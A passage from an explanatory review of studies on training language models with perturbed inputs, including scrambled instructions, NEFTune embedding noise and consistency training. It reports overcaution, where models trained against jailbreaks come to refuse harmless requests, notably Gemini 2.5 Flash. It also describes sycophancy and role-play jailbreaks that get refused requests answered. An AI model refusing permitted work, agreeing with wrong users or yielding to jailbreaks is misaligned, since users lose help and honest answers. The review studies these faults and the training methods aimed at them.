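The recurrent network gained most, and RoBERTa gained essentially nothing even with 500 examples. BERT's gain was in between, but much of it came from one dataset, MNLI. Even these small gains may be overstated, because taking the better of two kinds of edit gives the edited models twice as many chances to do well. The full sets were also small, with fewer than 9,000 examples each.

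Longpre and colleagues suggest that the amount of pre-training explains the difference, since XLNet and RoBERTa were pre-trained on much more text than BERT. They looked at film reviews that a recurrent network classified correctly only with edited training data, but that RoBERTa classified correctly without it. A hundred such reviews contained 206 words found nowhere else in the data, compared with 116 in a hundred random reviews; one of the hundred called a film "wishy-washy". Edited training data may help a small model handle unusual wording that was probably already in RoBERTa's pre-training text.

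Embedding perturbations still improved RoBERTa, so they evidently provide a benefit that pre-training doesn't. This is probably because they target whatever the current model handles badly, whereas random edits mostly produce variations it already handles. But FreeLB's gain on GLUE was smaller for RoBERTa (0.3 points) than for BERT (1.1), so better pre-training may reduce this benefit too.

The recurrent network is the closest comparison for Niu and Bansal's VHRED model, which was also recurrent and had no pre-training. VHRED's gain from Random Swap is therefore in line with the classification results. Those results give little reason to expect that Random Swap would improve a dialogue model built on RoBERTa or a more thoroughly pre-trained model.

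## Do today's instruction-tuned chat models benefit?

Training on perturbed inputs has not reliably improved instruction-tuned chat models' performance on clean inputs. Scrambling the words of training instructions barely changed most test scores. Adding random noise to embeddings during training led an automatic judge to prefer the models' answers far more often, but it also made the answers much longer, and later tests found smaller gains or none. Training models to ignore users' opinions and hostile wording mostly preserved their general knowledge, though some became more likely to refuse harmless requests. These tests cover models released up to 2025, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models have since overtaken them.

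### Scrambled instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) ran the closest modern counterpart to Niu and Bansal's experiment in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*. A typical training example for a chat model has an instruction, some text to apply it to, and a response. They edited only the instruction. For example, they changed "Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter, easier to understand form" to "Rewrite shorter given paragraph in a easier, the to understand form".

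The study used six kinds of edit. One deletes stopwords. The other five each affect about a quarter of the words, by shuffling, deleting or misspelling them, replacing them with words BERT predicts, or inserting words BERT predicts. The last few can change an instruction's meaning, so not all six are Should-Not-Change perturbations.

The researchers made five versions of the 122,806-example training set, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the instructions edited. They trained two sizes each of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 on every version. Each model went through its data once, so training was equally long with and without perturbed instructions. This removes the main weakness of the 2018 comparison.

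The tests were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), BBH (23 difficult reasoning tasks) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), all with clean instructions. The table compares training on unedited instructions with training on fully edited ones.

| Model | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 74.3 → 74.3 | 66.8 → 66.6 | 80.6 → 80.0 |
| Llama-8B | 65.8 → 66.0 | 63.0 → 66.2 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
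| Qwen-72B | 85.8 → 85.8 | 83.8 → 83.6 | 90.0 → 90.2 |
| Llama-70B | 78.1 → 78.6 | 81.8 → 81.7 | 82.3 → 82.0 |

The researchers also ran each test in a second format, for example asking for an answer without step-by-step reasoning. Across both formats, scores rose in 10 of the 24 comparisons, fell in 10 and did not change in four. The average change was a gain of 0.2 points. Llama-8B gained 3.2 points on BBH in one format and 2.2 in the other, and without those two results the average is almost exactly zero.

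There is reason to doubt the Llama-8B gains. As the share of perturbed training instructions rises from 0% to 100%, its BBH score goes 63.0, 66.0, 62.7, 62.9, 66.2, with no consistent trend. The model trained on clean instructions also did slightly better when a quarter of the test instructions were perturbed (63.4) than when none were (63.0). On the four perturbed versions of the test, it trailed the model trained only on perturbed instructions by just 0.3 to 0.9 points. It would be strange for perturbed training to help by 3.2 points on clean instructions but by less than one point on perturbed ones. More likely, something went wrong with the clean test for some of these models.

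The GSM8K results have a similar oddity. Qwen-7B, trained on unedited instructions, scored 12.6 when a quarter of the test instructions were perturbed and 44.6 when all of them were, which looks like a scoring fault. The clean GSM8K scores seem unaffected.

Alajrami and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs, but these runs are probably three tests of the same trained model rather than three separate trainings. The deviation on clean MMLU is 0.0 for every model, and separately trained models would be unlikely to agree that closely every time. The study also reports deviations for models without instruction tuning, which had no such training to repeat. It therefore doesn't show how much the scores would vary if someone repeated the training.

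The paper says that perturbed instructions can "in some cases" improve performance. For example, Qwen-7B scored 67.4 on BBH with 75% of instructions edited and 66.8 with none. But the paper compares each unperturbed model with four perturbed ones. If all five were equally good, one of the perturbed models would score highest 80% of the time by chance.

The most convincing improvement is in Llama-70B's MMLU scores, which fully perturbed training raised by 0.5 points in one format and 0.9 in the other. For comparison, ordinary instruction tuning had added only 2.3 and 1.3 points. But the same model's GSM8K scores fell by 0.3 and 0.8 points, so even for this model the benefit depends on the task.

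In a smaller experiment that comes closer to Random Swap, Alajrami and colleagues trained Llama-8B on one collection of 52,002 examples and shuffled 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the words in every instruction. The GSM8K score was 56.0 with no shuffling and 59.5, 60.5, 56.5 and 58.0 at those four levels, with standard deviations of about 2, so even shuffling every word did no visible harm.

They suggest that the model can work out the task from the accompanying text. Another possible explanation is that this stage of training teaches little about reading instructions, because the model already learned English word order in pre-training. Scrambling would then neither help nor hurt much, which would fit the earlier finding that word edits did not help RoBERTa.

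None of these benchmarks measures the quality of a conversation. The closest is TruthfulQA, in which a model answers questions that invite common misconceptions and two other models judge whether the answers are true and informative. Three of the four models did better on it after fully perturbed training. But in the shuffling experiment, the score fell from 60.2 to between 58.5 and 59.5 with partial shuffling and rose to 61.3 only with complete shuffling, so any effect seems inconsistent.

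### Random noise in the embeddings

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, reported a much larger gain from a simpler change. During instruction tuning, their program adds random numbers to the embeddings of each training example:

$$x'=x+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,u$$

Here *x* holds the embeddings of a text with *L* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers. Every entry of *u* is a random number between −1 and 1, and α sets the strength of the noise. A random number in that range has an average square of 1/3, so the total length of the noise is about

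$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\times\sqrt{\frac{Ld}{3}}=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt3}$$

however long the text is. With α = 5, that is about 2.9. A text of 512 tokens in a model with 4,096 numbers per token has about 2.1 million numbers in all, and none of them moves by more than 0.0035. In a 50-token text the limit is about 0.011, so each word of a short text gets more noise.

The noise is too weak to turn one word into another. Jain and colleagues checked 5,200 training examples and found that, at the noise strengths used in their experiments, no token's noisy embedding was closer to a different token's embedding than to its own. In Niu and Bansal's terms, the noise is a very safe Should-Not-Change perturbation.

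They tested the models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 compares each answer with one from Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and picks the better one. These are the results for LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, trained on four different collections:

| Training data | Wins, ordinary training | Wins, with noise | Characters per answer, ordinary | Characters per answer, with noise |
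|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.79% | 64.69% | 375 | 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.34% | 79.60% | 864 | 1,403 |
| ShareGPT | 68.74% | 76.28% | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.00% | 70.61% | 1,101 | 1,694 |

The 35-point gain on Alpaca, which people usually quote, is much larger than the other three gains, which are between 7 and 10 points. It also depends on the judge. When ChatGPT was the judge instead of GPT-4, the Alpaca model's score rose from 48.26% to 62.55%, a gain of 14 points.

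Noise also helped other models. It raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 trained on Evol-Instruct from 75.03% to 88.81%. LLaMA-2-Chat, which had already been trained extensively on human preferences, scored 74.44% after further ordinary training and 81.74% after the same training with noise. The noise made little difference on multiple-choice tests, including MMLU.

Longer training can't explain the gains, because the 7-billion-parameter models all trained for three epochs. Jain and colleagues tuned on the test itself, trying three noise strengths and keeping whichever scored best on AlpacaEval with ChatGPT as judge. This is a small concern, because models trained on Alpaca scored between 61% and 63% at all three strengths, far above the 48% without noise. A larger concern is that they used the same seed throughout, so there is only one training run of each kind.

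Their explanation is that ordinary instruction tuning overfits. On the Alpaca training examples, the model trained with noise had a higher loss than the ordinary model, even when they measured the loss without noise. On Evol-Instruct examples, which neither model had seen, the noise-trained model had a slightly lower loss. Its answers to the training instructions also shared less wording with the training responses. We would expect these results if noise acts as a penalty, and they are the kind of direct evidence that is missing for VHRED.

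Worst-case perturbations helped less than random noise in this test. LLaMA-1 trained on Evol-Instruct and judged by ChatGPT scored 62.30% with ordinary training, 63.48% with FreeLB's worst-case perturbations and 67.45% with random noise. Miyato and colleagues found the opposite order on film reviews, where random noise barely helped. The difference may lie in the task, since a classifier can't raise its score by writing longer responses, as a chat model can.

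### Did longer answers win over the judge?

The noise made answers longer in all four comparisons, and nearly three times as long for Alpaca. Because judges tend to prefer longer answers, Jain and colleagues tested whether length alone explained the gain. They took a model trained on Alpaca without noise and made it write more, either by asking for longer answers or by blocking the end-of-answer marker until it had produced 250 tokens.

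| Model | Wins, judged by GPT-4 | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.36% | 375 |
| Same model, not allowed to stop early | 38.58% | 1,111 |
| Same model, asked for a "long and comprehensive" response | 48.01% | 621 |
| Trained with noise | 61.99% | 1,058 |

Forcing the model to write longer answers added only 6 points, but this is a weak control. A model that can't stop when its answer is finished just keeps adding text, which is different from planning a longer answer. Asking for a long and comprehensive response is a fairer comparison, and it closed about half the gap even though the answers were still much shorter than those from the noise-trained model.

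Two other results support the claim that scores don't depend on length alone. Drawing the noise from a bell curve rather than a uniform distribution made the Alpaca model's answers even longer, at 1,371 characters, but slightly lowered its score with ChatGPT as judge, from 62.55% to 60.93%. The longer answers were hardly more repetitive than the short ones.

The researchers then judged 140 pairs of answers themselves. They preferred the noise-trained model 88 times and the ordinary one 30 times, with 22 draws, a difference far too large to be chance. However, they were judging results for their own paper, and although they saw the answers in random order, one was typically much longer than the other, so they could often have guessed which model wrote it. GPT-4 favored the noise-trained model even more strongly, giving it a win score of 92.8% on the same kind of comparison, against 74.6% from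 the human judges.

People probably did find the longer answers more useful. The Alpaca training responses average only 270 characters, so a model that imitates them closely will be brief even when a question needs a longer answer, and noise weakens that imitation. If this explanation is right, the gain is real, but much of it comes from correcting for training responses that are too short. A developer could get some of the same benefit by choosing better training data or asking for fuller answers.

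### Later tests of NEFTune

If noise mainly helps by making answers longer, it should help less when the training responses are already long. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) provides a test of this. It trained models on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, after a language model had refined them. It evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where win rates are much lower than on the original version because answers compete with those of a GPT-4 model.

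For Llama-2-7B, adding noise raised the win rate from 6.00% to 7.88%, with answers of almost the same length. For the other base models, the gain was at most 0.32 points. Noise also did not consistently improve scores on MT-Bench, where a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores its replies. MT-Bench is the only NEFTune comparison that goes beyond a single reply, though two turns are still much less than a real conversation.

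He, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TACOS*, got similar results with another way of choosing 1,000 training examples. These are also win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Base model | Wins without noise | Wins with noise | Characters without noise | Characters with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 8.12% | 9.64% | 1,643 | 1,904 |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.72% | 11.35% | 1,298 | 1,194 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.29% | 13.77% | 1,348 | 1,370 |

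All three scores rose, and length can't explain the 13-billion-parameter model's gain, because its answers got shorter. But the gains are small, and with 805 instructions, each score has a standard error of up to about one point. He and colleagues also report only one result for each setting. Their models trained on the same 1,000 examples 15 times, which makes overfitting more likely and should give noise a good chance of helping.

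*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) likewise reports that NEFTune can add to the benefit of another training method. Its evaluation used the original AlpacaEval, which does not adjust for answer length.

*Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (Cen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the least favourable results. It uses the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts the win rate to remove the advantage of longer answers. Over three sets of generated answers, Mistral-7B's win rate averaged 8.03% with ordinary training and 7.38% with NEFTune. When the models always chose the most probable next token, the win rates were 7.06% and 6.64%.

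The difference is too small to show that noise made the answers worse. The comparison is also imperfect, because Cen and colleagues used a public model as the ordinary one instead of training it themselves. They were also promoting their own methods and tried only one noise strength. Still, the large improvement disappeared once the judge corrected for length.

Their other comparisons trained both models in the same way:

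| Task | Ordinary training | NEFTune |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, wins against human-written ones | 27.03% | 27.21% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 56.76% | 55.85% |
| MATH (harder mathematics problems), accuracy | 13.11% | 12.13% |

The summarisation result is the best controlled of the NEFTune tests. It averages three training runs with noise and three without, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. Noise preserved performance but didn't improve it. The mathematics scores each fell by nearly a point, but they average three sets of answers from one trained model, so the drops may partly reflect chance in the training.

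The amount of training data could explain part of the disagreement. The chat model in this last study was trained on 200,000 conversations, compared with 52,000 short examples in Alpaca and 1,000 in the two studies that found small gains. If noise helps by preventing overfitting, it should help less with a large and varied dataset, where there is less overfitting to prevent. However, the base models and judges also differed, and no one seems to have varied only the size of the training set.

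Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, added noise to selected internal layers instead of the embeddings, so it isn't a perturbed input in the sense used here. Their best settings beat training without noise by about a point on several tests. For example, Mistral-7B scored 45.84 on BBH with noise and 44.34 without it. A one-point gain is weak evidence when it comes from the best of the various noise levels and layer choices they tried for each model.

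### Learning to ignore the user's opinion

Developers of chat models also use perturbed prompts to fix particular faults. One is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong. Another is vulnerability to jailbreaks, which reword a request the model would normally refuse, for example as a role-play, so that the model answers it.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two methods that teach a model to behave as though the extra wording weren't there. The simpler one, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), first records the model's own response *y* to a clean prompt. It then adds misleading text to the prompt and trains the model to give the same response, by minimising

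$$L=-\log P_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{wrapped}})$$

Suppose the model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The altered prompt adds that the user likes answer A, and training makes the model more likely to answer B to that prompt too.

This resembles Niu and Bansal's training on Should-Not-Change edits, except that the target is the model's own reply rather than a person's. If the model's original answer was wrong, the training reinforces the mistake. BCT is therefore meant to preserve behaviour on clean inputs, and there is no obvious reason why it would improve that behaviour.

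The second method, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the numbers inside the network. With *h* for the model's internal activations at token *t* and layer *l*, and *h*⁰ for those of the original model, it minimises the average over tokens and layers of

$$\bigl\|h_{t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}})-h^{0}_{t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\bigr\|^2$$

The average covers only the ending that the two prompts share, since that is where their tokens match. This method does not use responses.

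To see whether sycophancy training had damaged the models' knowledge, Irpan and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions:

| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

Judging by the published confidence intervals, five of these ten changes are too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Two are increases (Gemma 2 27B with BCT and Gemma 3 27B with ACT) and three are decreases (Gemma 2 2B with ACT, and Gemini with both methods). The paper says that BCT did not harm MMLU performance, which is fair for the Gemma models but slightly overstated for Gemini.

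The rises may come from practice with multiple-choice questions rather than from learning to ignore misleading text. Both the training prompts and MMLU use that format, and Irpan and colleagues themselves suggest that ACT might simply prepare a model for it. The "before" column can't rule this out because it shows models with no further training. A fair control would train each model for just as long on unaltered questions paired with its own answers. The researchers also tried several learning rates and reported the best run, while the original model had only one score.

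One comparison helps separate the effect of the perturbed prompts from that of the target responses. The researchers trained the same models on the same kind of altered questions, but with responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model. Gemini's MMLU score dropped from 90.3 to 66.4, compared with a drop of about one point when it was trained on its own responses. For a strong model, poor target responses can evidently do far more damage than perturbed prompts.

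This matters for anyone repeating the 2018 method on a modern model. VHRED had no better training data than the replies in the Ubuntu chats, but a current model might get worse if trained to imitate them, whether or not the input messages are scrambled.

### Training against jailbreaks

Safety training on hostile prompts may harm performance on clean inputs in a different way, by making the model refuse harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues built a training set of jailbreaks for each model, keeping only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. Besides BCT and ACT, they tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred response, here the refusal, more probable relative to a rejected one.

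All three methods made the models harder to jailbreak. BCT reduced the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. The table shows the percentage of harmless but dangerous-looking requests that the models answered, averaged over two test sets with about 190 requests in total.

| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 82.5 | 79.8 | 81.6 | 76.3 |
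| Gemma 2 27B | 83.9 | 81.3 | 85.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.8 | 89.2 | 94.8 | 88.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.1 | 91.2 | 97.1 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.8 | 75.5 | 88.3 | 73.8 |

BCT and DPO lowered the share of harmless requests that every model answered. Most of the drops are individually small enough to be chance, but Gemini's are not. After BCT, Gemini refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in one of the two sets, having answered 98% before. ACT preserved helpfulness better, with small rises for three of the Gemma models, but it stopped far fewer jailbreaks. The same attacks on Gemini still succeeded 52.2% of the time after ACT, down from 67.8%.

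These requests are clean inputs, because nobody altered them for the test, but they are not typical. The researchers chose them to provoke mistaken refusals, so an ordinary user would notice much less change. The test also records only whether a model answered, not how good the answer was.

Part of the loss in helpfulness probably comes from the choice of examples rather than from perturbation itself. Every target response in the jailbreak training set is a refusal, so a model can lower its training loss by refusing more often in general. The way the researchers selected their final models also contributed for Gemini, since some other BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but improved safety less.

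The Gemma 3 models kept their general knowledge. After BCT against jailbreaks, the smaller one scored 65.9 on MMLU and the larger one 82.7, compared with 65.9 and 81.4 for the original models in the sycophancy experiment. Gemini scored 85.4, compared with 90.3 for the original. If the two experiments ran MMLU in the same way, Gemini lost almost five points, several times its loss from sycophancy training.

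Work from 2026 still treats clean performance mainly as something to preserve. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compares four consistency methods on five models and includes clean MMLU accuracy as a "capability check". *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that consistency training can worsen existing misalignment. This risk arises because the method extends the model's behavior on clean prompts, good or bad, to more prompts.

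Irpan and colleagues expect that developers could avoid most of the unnecessary refusals by also training on harmless requests that look suspicious, paired with helpful answers, as they usually do in safety training. These pairs would act much like Should-Change examples. The researchers left them out to compare the methods on their own, so unnecessary refusals may be less common in normal practice than in the table.
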